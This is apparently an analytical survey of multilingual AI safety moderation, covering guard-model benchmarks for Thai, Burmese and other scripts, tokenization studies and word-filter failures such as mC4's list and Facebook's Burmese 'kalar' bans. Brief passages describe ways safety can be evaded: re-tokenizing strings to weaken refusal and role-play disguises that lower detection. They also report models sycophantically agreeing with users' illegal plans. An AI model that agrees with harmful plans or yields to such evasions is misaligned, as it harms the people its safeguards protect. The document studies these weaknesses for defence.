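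*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) shows that changing only how a string is split into tokens can weaken refusal in safety-trained models. Unfamiliar spelling can't explain this, because the string itself is unchanged. However, ordinary typed messages get the tokenizer's standard split, which is also the one the model was trained on. The result therefore shows that refusal can depend on the split, but it doesn't establish that the standard splits of Thai or Nepali cause misses.

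### Fewer tokens without fewer errors

If splitting text into many small tokens were the main problem, using fewer tokens should improve the results. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on a task unrelated to moderation. Models received two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and had to say whether both belong to the same person. All 601 pairs of names have documented forms in Devanagari and in Latin letters.

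When the questions were in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected over 99% of the non-matching pairs in both scripts, so almost all of its errors were "no" answers to matching pairs.

The Devanagari names took about three times as many tokens as the Latin ones. Gopal and colleagues romanized them with five automatic schemes, which cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but accuracy did not reliably recover. It did recover when they used each name's established Latin spelling. That result is unsurprising because the test nearly repeats the original Latin one, but it shows that the automatic romanizations lacked the established spelling, which they matched for less than 5% of the names.

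Familiar spelling therefore seems to matter more here than the number of tokens. The tokenizer may still contribute, because a familiar name also tends to consist of familiar tokens. The established spellings are probably shorter too, at five or six tokens if the three-to-one ratio holds. But if token count were the main cause, cutting it by a third to a half should have produced at least some reliable improvement. Gemma and Llama also split Devanagari less finely than Qwen, and their answers still depended on the script.

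A badly placed threshold explained much more. The model answers "yes" when its internal score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no", which means that the difference between them is above zero. Gopal and colleagues added a single constant to this difference for all the Devanagari pairs, after choosing the constant on a separate set of names. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs, rose from 0.525 to 0.879, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe that they had trained on the model's internal states for Latin names reached 0.933 on the Devanagari ones. The constant therefore closed most of the gap to the probe:

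(0.879 − 0.525) / (0.933 − 0.525) = 87%

The model now recognized 81% of the matching pairs instead of 6%, and wrongly accepted 5% of the non-matching pairs instead of 1%. It had most of the information it needed, but its threshold for answering "yes" had been too high.

Some of that information may be the two names' similarity in spelling, since a classifier that compared only spelling also scored 0.933. When Gopal and colleagues chose non-matching names that resembled each other more closely, the probe scored 0.908 and the spelling classifier scored 0.796, so the probe was probably using more than spelling.

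The threshold is only part of the explanation, because the scores were also less reliable in Devanagari. They were less reliable in Malayalam too, where a randomly chosen matching pair scored higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% in Latin letters. That ranking was still good, but the model recognized only 5.3% of the matching Malayalam pairs because nearly all their scores were below the threshold.

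Guard models often work in a similar way, by comparing a harm score with a threshold. The Bangla results described earlier allow a rough check of whether the threshold is at fault there too. Moving a threshold changes misses and false alarms in opposite directions. With romanized prompts, IndicGuard's miss rate doubled while its false alarm rate fell by more than half, as expected if its scores dropped while the threshold stayed the same. PolyGuard's miss rate and false alarm rate both rose, so the threshold can't be the only cause, and PolyGuard must have become worse at telling harmful prompts from safe ones.

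### Scarce data and bad splits

The effects of scarce data and tokenization are hard to separate because languages with little training text usually also get few vocabulary entries. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models preferred an answer that agreed with the user over one that disagreed or refused. The users' statements ranged from harmless opinions about diets to plans for illegal acts. Across 38 languages, general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen agreed more often in languages with more tokens per word. Mistral 7B agreed in 28.0% of cases in languages with plenty of data and in 57.2% of cases in five languages with almost none (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia).

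Shah and colleagues call their results causal evidence that safety training depends on the vocabulary, but the results can't establish this because the amount of data varies along with the tokens. Their main example is Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages that did well in most of those languages and badly in Khmer and Lao. They credit its tokenizer, but its developers also trained it on Indian languages. Gopal and colleagues note that Sarvam-M derives from Mistral Small 3.1. If it kept that model's tokenizer, as models usually do when trained further, the improvement must have come from the training.

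The method adds uncertainty because the models chose between two fixed answers, so a model that couldn't read the text at all might agree about half the time. Average agreement rates in the five languages with the least data were between 35% and 57%, which may partly reflect guessing. Guessing is a poor explanation for the results on safety-critical topics in languages like Khmer and Lao, where several models agreed more than 70% of the time. Shah and colleagues also counted words by splitting at spaces, which doesn't work for Khmer, Lao or Thai.

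Bad splits might matter mainly when data is scarce. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in questions about dates. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps the English "October" whole but splits the Hausa *Oktoba* into *O*, *kt* and *oba*. Models that broke up dates more did much worse at date arithmetic in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but hardly worse in English (−0.17). In an analysis of 285,000 answers to all the date questions, broken-up dates also predicted errors in Hausa and Arabic but hardly at all in English, German and Chinese.

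One possible explanation is that models see split dates so often in English, German and Chinese that they learn to put them back together. The evidence is only correlational, however, and the division between languages is coarse. Bhatia and colleagues class Arabic as a language with little data, although the text collection they use as a guide has 28 gigabytes of Arabic and 47 of Chinese.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenizers by training a model with each one on the same mix of 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer affected how well the models predicted text in every language, and the effect was generally larger in languages with less training text. Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokenizer made predictions worse in every language.

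When Meister and colleagues gave languages with little data a larger share of the tokenizer's training text, predictions in those languages got worse, although a larger share of the vocabulary might be expected to help them. Perhaps each new token appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. A larger share of the training text normally gives a language longer tokens, so this result is hard to explain if finer splitting is always harmful. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the writing system from that of the amount of data.

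### The missing experiment

None of these experiments, and apparently no other study published as of December 2026, compares guard models that differ only in their tokenizers, using texts labelled for harm in several scripts. Meister and colleagues' experiment comes close, and its languages include Thai, Chinese and Japanese. But it measured text prediction, grammar, inference and general knowledge, and had no labels for harm.

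In *TokSuite*, another close attempt, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same design, starting values and mix of data but different tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The test questions cover general knowledge, arithmetic and science. They have ordinary and altered forms in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, and some of the Chinese ones are in pinyin.

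ByT5's results are evidence against a simple link between fine splitting and failure. ByT5 treats every byte as a token, so a Chinese character usually becomes three tokens. It handled altered text much better than the models with ordinary tokenizers, despite being trained on less text. A byte-level model always receives a word in the same small pieces, and a typing error changes only a few of them. With an ordinary tokenizer, one changed letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. This suggests that unstable splits may harm performance more than fine ones do.

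Both groups have published their models, which have roughly a billion parameters, about the size of a small guard. A researcher could use Meister and colleagues' models, which have already learned some Thai, to run the missing experiment:

1. Train each model further as a guard, with the same labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
2. Test all the guards on the same messages in Thai script with and without spaces between words, in romanized Thai as people really type it, and in English.
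3. Adjust each guard's threshold so that the false alarm rate is the same in every written form, say 5%, and then compare the miss rates.
4. Repeat the training with more and with less labelled Thai text.
5. Repeat everything with different random starting values to see how much the results vary by chance.

Every guard would receive the same spellings, so unfamiliar spelling couldn't explain a difference between tokenizers on the same text. Equal false alarm rates would rule out a badly placed threshold as the cause. The fourth step would show how much depends on scarce data.

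The researcher would also have to decide whether to train the models on equal numbers of tokens or equal amounts of text. Both groups trained their models on the same number of tokens, so models with longer tokens were trained on more text. In *TokSuite*, the amount was about 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer and 100 with ByT5's. A guard with longer Thai tokens might miss less harm because it was trained on more Thai text. Altıntaş and colleagues checked for this by training four models on equal amounts of text, and a guard experiment would need a similar check.

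If miss rates in Thai differed widely between tokenizers no matter how much labelled text the guards were trained on, tokenization would be a cause in its own right. If the differences shrank as the labelled text increased, bad splits would mainly make scarce data harder to learn from. If all the guards missed about the same share of harmful Thai text, developers who want to catch more of it would do better to collect examples than to replace the tokenizer.

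## Comparisons of guard models across languages

No published experiment compares guards that differ only in their tokenizers, but several studies have tested many existing guards on the same messages in many languages. Guards do about as well in Thai, which is written without spaces between words, as in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which use spaces and have similar amounts of training text. They usually do worst in Burmese, which is also unspaced. This suggests that unspaced writing is not the main cause of misses, since guards would then do worse in Thai too.

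### Fourteen filters in eight languages

The most useful test for this question is *SEA-SafeguardBench*, by Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025). They used Google's translation program to translate 600 English prompts from three existing test sets into seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia, then had fluent speakers correct the results. Two of the languages, Thai and Burmese, are written without spaces between words. Tamil, which is spoken in Singapore, has spaces between words but writes most vowels as marks. Lao and Khmer are missing because the researchers found no qualified annotators.

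The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the filter's precision averaged over the whole range of recall as its threshold varies. A perfect filter scores 100. A filter that guesses at random scores about 58, the percentage of prompts that are harmful. That percentage is based on the published false alarm rates, which imply that 251 of the 600 prompts are safe.

The second column of numbers below shows this score averaged over ten guard models and four commercial services. The miss rates are derived from the published F1 scores and false alarm rates.

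| Language | Spaces | Mean score, 14 filters | Llama Guard 3 8B missed | PolyGuard-Ministral missed | OpenAI Moderation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | between words | 87.2 | 21% | 8% | 46% |
| Indonesian | between words | 84.0 | 27% | 11% | 60% |
| Thai | between phrases | 83.6 | 29% | 13% | 64% |
| Vietnamese | between syllables | 83.4 | 26% | 11% | 59% |
| Malay | between words | 82.2 | 30% | 12% | 65% |
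| Tagalog | between words | 77.9 | 29% | 22% | 78% |
| Tamil | between words | 76.8 | 31% | 19% | 88% |
| Burmese | not between words | 72.2 | 43% | 24% | 100% |

All fourteen filters scored higher in Thai than in Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet and puts spaces between words but probably has less training text. Six filters scored higher in Thai than in Vietnamese, seven scored lower and one scored the same. Twelve of the fourteen scored lowest in Burmese.

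OpenAI's service flagged none of the Burmese prompts, and its score of 58.3 is no better than guessing. LionGuard 2, a small detector trained on people's chat messages, also scored 58.3 in Burmese. But X-Guard scored 83.0 in Burmese and 84.0 in English, so the Burmese script doesn't make a large gap between the two languages inevitable.

PolyGuard-Ministral had low miss rates, but it flagged between 31% and 39% of the safe prompts in every language, while OpenAI's service flagged at most 5%. Thresholds also explain some of the differences between languages. The smallest Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, missed about 27% of harmful prompts in English and 90% in Burmese, while its false alarm rate fell from 12.4% to 2.4%. A lower threshold would catch some of those misses, and Tasawong and colleagues found that two larger guards had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1 instead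 of the usual 0.5. But the small guard's threshold-free score also fell, from 90.1 in English to 71.9 in Burmese, so it was worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from safe ones in Burmese.

### Models that share a tokenizer

Some of the models in this test share a tokenizer, so the test shows how much scores can vary when the token splits are the same. Llama Guard 3 8B inherits its tokenizer from Llama 3.1, and the researchers also asked two sizes of Llama 3.1 itself to judge each prompt.

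| Model | English | Thai | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.8 | 84.9 | 82.2 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.7 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 92.2 | 87.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 93.0 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.1 points lower in Burmese than in English. The gap was 5.4 points for the larger model and 8.2 for the guard, although all three receive the same tokens. Much of the small model's weakness in Burmese is therefore not due to the tokenizer alone. Bad token splits may still harm a small model more than a large one.

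The two PolyGuard models show the opposite pattern. One is built on Qwen2.5 and the other on Mistral's Ministral. The Ministral version scored only 0.8 points higher in English, but 6.5 higher in Burmese and 8.7 higher in Tamil. Both languages' scripts write vowels as marks, and Qwen2.5's letters-only rule splits words at those marks. Harm from this rule could explain the larger gaps, but so could more Tamil and Burmese in Ministral's training data, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

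The letters-only rule can't fully explain the lower scores in Burmese. ShieldGemma's tokenizer doesn't have this rule, yet the 9-billion-parameter version scored 75.4 in Burmese, compared with 86.0 in English and 85.4 in Thai.

The filters did even better on Thai when they judged chatbot replies instead of prompts. All three PolyGuard models scored higher on Thai replies than on English ones, and PolyGuard-Qwen 8B scored 9 points higher (89.1 against 80.1). PolyGuard's training data covers 17 languages. Tasawong and colleagues count one of them as Southeast Asian, and these scores suggest that it is Thai. (Their count may be wrong, since they also count only one in MultiJail, a test that includes Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese.) If PolyGuard was trained on Thai, labelled text was enough to bring its Thai scores level with English, even though Thai is written without spaces between words.

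### Local topics

The 600 prompts cover subjects that English-speaking researchers chose. A second part of *SEA-SafeguardBench* asks about local matters such as landmarks, festivals and public figures, with 420 to 480 prompts for each country. Annotators wrote each one in both English and the local language, so the topic stays the same when the language changes. Half the prompts are harmful, and guessing would score 50. The figures are again averages over the fourteen filters:

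| Country and language | English version | Local version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 94.8 | 93.8 | 1.0 |
| Vietnam, Vietnamese | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3.2 |
| Malaysia, Malay | 92.8 | 88.5 | 4.3 |
| Thailand, Thai | 90.4 | 83.8 | 6.6 |
| Philippines, Tagalog | 96.5 | 85.5 | 11.0 |
| Singapore, Tamil | 95.4 | 84.0 | 11.4 |
| Myanmar, Burmese | 96.2 | 78.1 | 18.1 |

Thai again falls in the middle. The filters scored 10 points lower on the Thai prompts than on the Indonesian ones, but 4.4 of those points were already missing in the English versions, so that part of the gap came from the Thai topics or the labels annotators gave them. Testing only the local-language versions would have made the whole gap look like an effect of the Thai language or its script.

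The third part of the benchmark consists of requests for content that breaks local rules or taboos. Guards scored about 36 points lower on these than on the general prompts, in both English and the regional languages, and Tasawong and colleagues take this as a sign that guards lack cultural knowledge. Much of the drop comes from the scoring. About half of these prompts are labelled "sensitive", which the benchmark counts as safe, so only 22% count as harmful. This lowers the score for guessing from 58 to 22, also a drop of 36 points. When the researchers left out the sensitive prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B's average rose from 56.7 to 89.9 in English and from 45.1 to 78.4 in the regional languages.

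The Burmese results on this part are very weak evidence because only 8 of the 215 prompts about Myanmar are labeled harmful. The drop of more than 11 points between the English and regional versions is better evidence because both versions have the same labels.

### Tests made by machine translation

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers more unsegmented scripts. Its benchmark, SEALSBench, contains 29,604 English prompts and Google translations of them into Chinese and eight Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 41% of ordinary harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other nine languages together. OpenAI's service missed 40% in English and 71% in the others, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 missed about 55% in both. The paper charts the results for each language but discusses only the averages, so the benchmark adds little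 on Khmer or Lao specifically.

They also report larger drops for prompts that disguise the request, such as role-play instructions. Those figures compare disguised prompts in all ten languages with undisguised ones in English, so they don't measure the effect of language.

Shan and colleagues made SEALGuard by training SeaLLM, a general model for Southeast Asian languages, on 5% of the benchmark. SEALGuard caught 97% of the harmful prompts in the test portion, while SeaLLM without this training caught 15%. 99% of the prompts SEALGuard flagged were harmful.

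However, the test may have been easy, because all the safe prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and all the harmful ones come from five other collections. A model can therefore score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well as the one with 7 billion (an F1 of 97.3 against 98.1), which is consistent with an easy test. The result shows that a small amount of training can work across all ten languages on this kind of test, but it doesn't show how SEALGuard would handle prompts from other sources.

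Translation can also change what a prompt asks. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, notes that translation can weaken harmful intent or change the correct label. The team checked each translated training example again and removed those whose meaning no longer matched the original. A benchmark that copies the English label without such a check will sometimes record a correct verdict as a miss, for example when a translation program has turned a harmful request into a harmless one and the guard lets it through.

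PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that accompanies PolyGuard, has a similar risk. It has 29,325 prompts, exactly 17 times as many as the 1,725 in the English test WildGuardTest, so it seems to be one English set in 17 languages. According to Tasawong and colleagues, people verified only some of its labels and translations.

A later comparison suggests how much this could matter. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) ran nine guards on both the human-corrected prompts and a machine-translated set called SEALS. For eight of the nine, the drop from English was larger on the machine-translated set. PolyGuard-Ministral dropped 5.5 points on the corrected prompts and 16.5 on the machine-translated ones. Poor translations could explain the larger drops, but so could different topics or a different mix of languages. The two groups also give different sources for the prompts. Tasawong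 and colleagues name WildGuardMix, which isn't among the six collections that Shan and colleagues list.

### A guard trained on regional text

SEA-Guard is the clearest sign that training can close much of the gap. Its developers used language models to write prompts and replies about local customs, food, politics and other subjects, and then to label and filter them, producing about 870,000 examples for each language. They trained three guards on this data, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, starting from general models that already did well in Southeast Asian languages.

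| Guard | General prompts, English | General prompts, regional | Local topics, English | Local topics, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 94.8 | 91.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 95.9 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

Tasawong and colleagues report that the 12-billion-parameter version's scores on the cultural tests differ by less than one point between the regional languages, which include Thai and Burmese. The training didn't add spaces to either script, so a guard can evidently learn to judge unspaced text nearly as well as spaced text, at least on prompts like these.

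One reason for caution is that the same group wrote the benchmark and designed the training data around similar cultural subjects. SEA-Guard also started from stronger regional models than most of its competitors, so the extra examples may not fully explain its results. Native speakers who checked a sample rated 8.2% of it as poor, mostly in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched between Thai, English and Burmese and the labels were wrong. Scores from different papers are also too imprecise for small differences to matter. The group published scores of 87.5 in 2025 and 68.8 in 2026 for the same guard, PolyGuard-Ministral, on the same English replies.

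The tests also included harmful prompts with extra spaces inserted. The spaces lowered the harm scores from Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, while SEA-Guard's scores stayed high. Because the spaces didn't mark real word boundaries, the experiment doesn't show whether adding spaces between Thai or Burmese words would help.

### Hard prompts, weak models and difficult languages

Average scores can't show whether a low result in Thai comes from a few badly translated prompts, from one weak model, or from something that affects all Thai text. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

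The study tests refusal by chat models, not guards. It covers 16 commercial models, most of them at several settings for the randomness of their replies, which makes 61 configurations. Each one answered MultiJail's 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million replies in total. The probability that configuration *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

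P(safe) = σ(α*ᵢ* [(θ*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼL*) − (β*ᵢ* + γ*L* + τ*ᵢL*)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ, how safe the configuration is in general, and δ, how much safer or less safe it is in this language
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes prompts in general
- τ, how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict
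- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones

Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0.5, with α = 1 and δ = 0. In English the probability of a safe reply is σ(1.5), or 82%. If Thai adds γ = 0.3 to every prompt, the probability falls to 77%. If this prompt also has τ = 0.7 in Thai, perhaps because of a mistranslation, it falls to 62%.

A general effect can look the same as many separate ones. If all the Thai prompts are a little harder, the method could account for this by raising γ once or by raising τ 315 times, once for each prompt. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues hold τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that behave most alike across languages and bias the method toward values of τ near zero for all the others.

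They then counted how many of the other 275 prompts had a τ larger than the language's general effect. The share was 44% for Javanese and 34% for Swahili, both of which normally use Latin letters and spaces. It was between 17% and 27% for the remaining seven languages (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese). Chinese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so unspaced writing doesn't seem to create an unusual number of problem prompts.

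This is weaker evidence against a script effect than it appears, because a script that made every Thai prompt slightly harder would raise γ without changing these shares. The choice of the 40 reference prompts is also least reliable when all effects go in the same direction. In a simulation where half the prompts were harder in other languages and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were faulty, compared with 50% when prompts were chosen at random. When the simulated effects were distributed as in the real data, 27% were faulty.

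The differences between developers are harder to explain by script. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, while all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek were least safe in English. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, and only 2.2% of the Grok replies that the researchers checked showed a failure to understand the prompt. The scripts are the same for every model, so the differences must come from how developers built and trained the models.

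Zhang and colleagues' method predicted whether a reply was safe mostly from the model and the prompt, and knowing the language added less. When they left out a whole language and then predicted the safety of replies in it, a randomly chosen safe reply received a higher predicted safety than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. With all languages included, the figure was about 94%.

Translation errors mattered mainly for the extreme cases. Native speakers found problems in 11% of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. In one severe error, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Of 30 prompts with perfect translations but extreme values of τ, speakers thought 12 involved something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in the other language.

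### What the tests cover

The table shows where the unsegmented scripts and Tibetan appear in these tests and guards, and in three earlier studies for comparison.

| Test or guard | Thai | Lao | Khmer | Burmese | Tibetan | Chinese | Japanese | Romanized or code-mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| SEALSBench and SEALGuard | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |
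| *SEA-SafeguardBench* | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| SEA-Guard | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – | some, by accident |
| Refusal tests by Aziz and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Chinese posts by Yang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes, only pinyin |
| *BanglaShield* | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

The pinyin versions of the posts by Yang and colleagues are the only deliberately romanized text in the table from a language written without spaces between words. None of these works tests Tibetan. The Southeast Asian comparisons also leave out CultureGuard, a multilingual guard trained on data generated by language models.

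The evidence for Chinese and Japanese comes from refusals. Chinese looks typical in the item-response study. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Chinese and Japanese are in the group of languages in which models refused most often, though that is a group average and one of the two could still be weak. Even so, together with the Thai guard scores, these results make it very hard to defend the prediction that unspaced scripts always do worse.

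It could still be that missing word boundaries hurt guard performance only when training text is scarce. The Burmese results fit this explanation, but scarce text alone could also account for them. *SEA-SafeguardBench* has no language written with spaces between words that clearly has as little training text as Burmese. Burmese also differs from the other languages in its vowel marks, the quality of its translations and the topics its annotators chose. Testing more guards wouldn't separate these causes, because every guard would face the same combination. A fairer test would use the same human-checked prompts to compare Burmese, Khmer and Lao with Sinhala and Amharic, which have little training text but mark word boundaries.

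## Word filters and moderation in deployed systems

In deployed systems, the best-documented failures of word lists in unspaced scripts are false alarms. Filtering with one list removed more than half of the Chinese text from a large training collection, and Facebook suspended a user in Myanmar over a joke about bean soup. Misses are harder to document because a missed insult looks like any other post, while someone whose harmless post disappears knows that something went wrong.

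### A list that removed half the Chinese text

*mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes mC4, a collection of web pages in 101 languages that Google Research built to train language models. mC4 is adapted from C4, an earlier English collection. Both projects deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad words". This filter affects which texts a model learns from, but doesn't block anything a user types.

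Several of C4's filtering rules were designed for English. One deleted every line that did not end in an English punctuation mark. Xue and colleagues dropped this rule because many languages don't use those marks, and instead required each page to have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. But "The student goes to school" has 26 characters in English and five in Chinese, so a Chinese page needs far more content to pass than an English one.

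The word list did more damage. *UniMax* (2023) rebuilt the collection for a later set of models and looked for terms that each removed more than 10% of the pages in a language. All of them were Chinese or Japanese terms that also occur inside common, harmless words. Such an overlap occurs with the character 幹, which can be an obscenity but is also part of 幹活 ("to work") and 枝幹 ("trunk and branches"). Removing the problem terms from the lists more than doubled the Chinese part of the collection.

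A few coincidences can do this because one match deletes a whole page. If false matches occur at random at a rate of *r* per character, a page of *L* characters is lost with probability

P(lost) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*

If a harmless word that contains a listed term appears on average once in every 5,000 characters, a page of 600 characters, the shortest that mC4 accepts, has an 11% chance of deletion. A page of 5,000 characters has a 63% chance. The English collection fits this pattern. Its list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the deleted pages were on average about three times as long as the others.

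A filter that accepts a match only between spaces or punctuation marks misses nearly every entry in Chinese or Thai. It also misses words in some languages that use spaces. Arabic writers attach "and" to the next word, so a filter that lists كتاب ("book") would miss وكتاب ("and a book").

One program for running web forums worked this way for years. It put the word-edge marker \b around each entry on a moderator's list, so the entry 测试 ("test") never matched inside 这是一个测试文本 ("this is a test text"). The English entry "Test" also failed when Chinese characters were directly beside it, as in 我的Test很好 ("my Test is good"). Users complained in 2017, and the developers soon let moderators write their own search patterns, but they didn't change the default until February 2026. The program now treats every Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Lao, Burmese, Khmer or Tibetan character as a word boundary.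 This amounts to a substring search in those scripts, so a short entry can now cause the same false alarms as in mC4.

The mC4 case also makes it harder to say whether misses come from bad units or scarce data, because a filter that used the wrong text unit made Chinese training text scarcer. Chinese has so much text that the loss probably does a model little harm, but it would matter for a language with little text. Word lists can also leave a model with few examples of harmful language to learn from. *UniMax* therefore kept a random 0.1% of the pages with listed words, expecting this to help with tasks such as detecting toxic text.

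### Facebook and a Burmese slur

In May 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained the Burmese word *kalar* (ကုလား), often a slur against Muslims and people of South Asian origin. On 29 May the news site Rappler reported an uproar after dozens of users said Facebook had temporarily barred them. Some said Facebook had blocked them for other words that contain the same sound.

Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) gives the example of *kalar pae* ("chickpea" or "split pea"). WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* adds *kala-awe thee*, a very spicy chili. According to *Who Owns a Word?*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Facebook suspended Yarzar Soe-Oo for a joke that mentioned a chair (*kalar htaing*) and a soup made with Indian beans (*kalar pal hin*).

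Burmese is written without spaces between words, but better word boundaries would have prevented at most some of these errors. If a dictionary listed the Burmese word for "chair" as a single word, a whole-word search would no longer find the slur inside it. The word for "chickpea" is less certain, because a segmenter might divide it into *kalar* and *pae*, and the search would then find the slur as a separate word. The romanized spelling already has a space there, so a whole-word filter for Latin letters would flag it too.

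Word filters can't show what the writer meant. Global Voices notes that *kalar* has traditionally referred to people of Indian origin and can simply mean "Indian". People also have to write the word to discuss or condemn it. Richard Allan, then a Facebook vice president, wrote in 2017 that deciding whether a word is hate speech requires context, but EFF found that Facebook often removed posts containing *kalar* regardless of context.

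It is less clear whether a program or a person made these decisions. An automatic substring search would produce these errors, but so would reviewers who had been told to remove a keyword and did not know Burmese well. Facebook's figures suggest it relied heavily on user reports at the time. Of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, it had found only 13% before anyone reported it.

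The case also can't provide an error rate, because dozens of complaints don't show how many posts Facebook removed, how many of those were harmless, or how many real insults it missed. WIRED reports that angry users blamed the mistake on members of Myanmar's tech community, who had been helping Facebook find dangerous content.

### Two encodings for Burmese

Facebook's filters had another problem in Myanmar, where most devices used the Zawgyi font instead of Unicode. In the word နေ ("sun"), for example, the vowel sign appears to the left of the consonant. Zawgyi stores them in that order, while Unicode stores the consonant first. A list entry typed in Unicode therefore doesn't match the same word typed in Zawgyi, although each looks right on its own kind of device.

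Google had to deal with the same problem in its search engine, as Carr, Hoffman and Swartz explained in *Fixing Burmese* (2018), a Unicode conference presentation. For Facebook, it was also a safety problem. The company acknowledged in *Integrating autoconversion* (September 2019) that the lack of a single standard made it harder to detect harmful content automatically and to train classifiers. Training examples are split between the two encodings. If a classifier has 1,000 labelled posts, half in each encoding, it can learn any one spelling of many words from only 500 of them. The split therefore further reduces the usable data where there is already little, as the word list did for Chinese.

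Posts in one encoding also looked garbled to users whose devices used the other. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) names font display as one reason few people reported harmful posts in Burmese.

Facebook's remedy was to convert all posts to Unicode before its classifiers read them. To guess which encoding each writer had used, the company relied on myanmar-tools, a free library from Google, and trained a model on public Facebook posts whose encoding it already knew. In simplified form, the model compares two probabilities:

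odds of Zawgyi = P(code points | Zawgyi) / P(code points | Unicode)

Zawgyi is easier to distinguish from Unicode in longer texts. If each code point is on average 1.5 times as likely in Zawgyi as in Unicode, ten code points give odds of about 58 to 1 in favor of Zawgyi, but three give only 3.4 to 1. Facebook found that detection was less accurate on short messages and comments. A short insult is therefore more likely than a long post to reach the classifier in the wrong encoding.

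Some writers published the same text in both Zawgyi and Unicode in one post, so that everyone could read it. A program needs to divide such a post before identifying the encodings, or it will misread half of the text. Zawgyi was made only for Burmese and reuses code points that Unicode assigns to minority languages in the same script, such as Shan and Mon. A detector trained only on Burmese could therefore mistake correct Shan text for Zawgyi, and converting that text would turn it into nonsense.

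Facebook published no miss rates from before and after the conversion. The closest figure is the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it, which rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018. The conversion of all posts probably explains little of this rise, because the 2019 article dates the conversion to "about a year ago", which is after the second quarter of 2018. However, Facebook had used a less accurate converter before then.

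The 52% also leaves out hate speech that nobody found, so it doesn't measure recall. It can rise even when detection stays the same. Suppose Facebook's systems find 130 posts and users report another 870, so the share is 13%. If the systems still find 130 but users report only 120, the share is 52%. Facebook attributed the actual rise to its investment in detection and staff, which may be right, but it also said that users reported few posts in Burmese.

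### Amazon's language lists

Companies that build on language models can buy ready-made filters, such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, whose documentation is unusually specific about languages. The product's word filter blocks listed words and phrases. Its content filters are classifiers for harmful text and for prompt attacks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its rules. Its denied-topics filter blocks subjects that the customer describes, such as investment advice.

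The undated European edition of AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business) sorts languages into two levels. For "optimized and supported" languages, AWS has tuned and tested its models. For merely "supported" ones, it has tested them but not tuned them. The table shows the levels for languages and written forms that matter here, in the more capable Standard tier:

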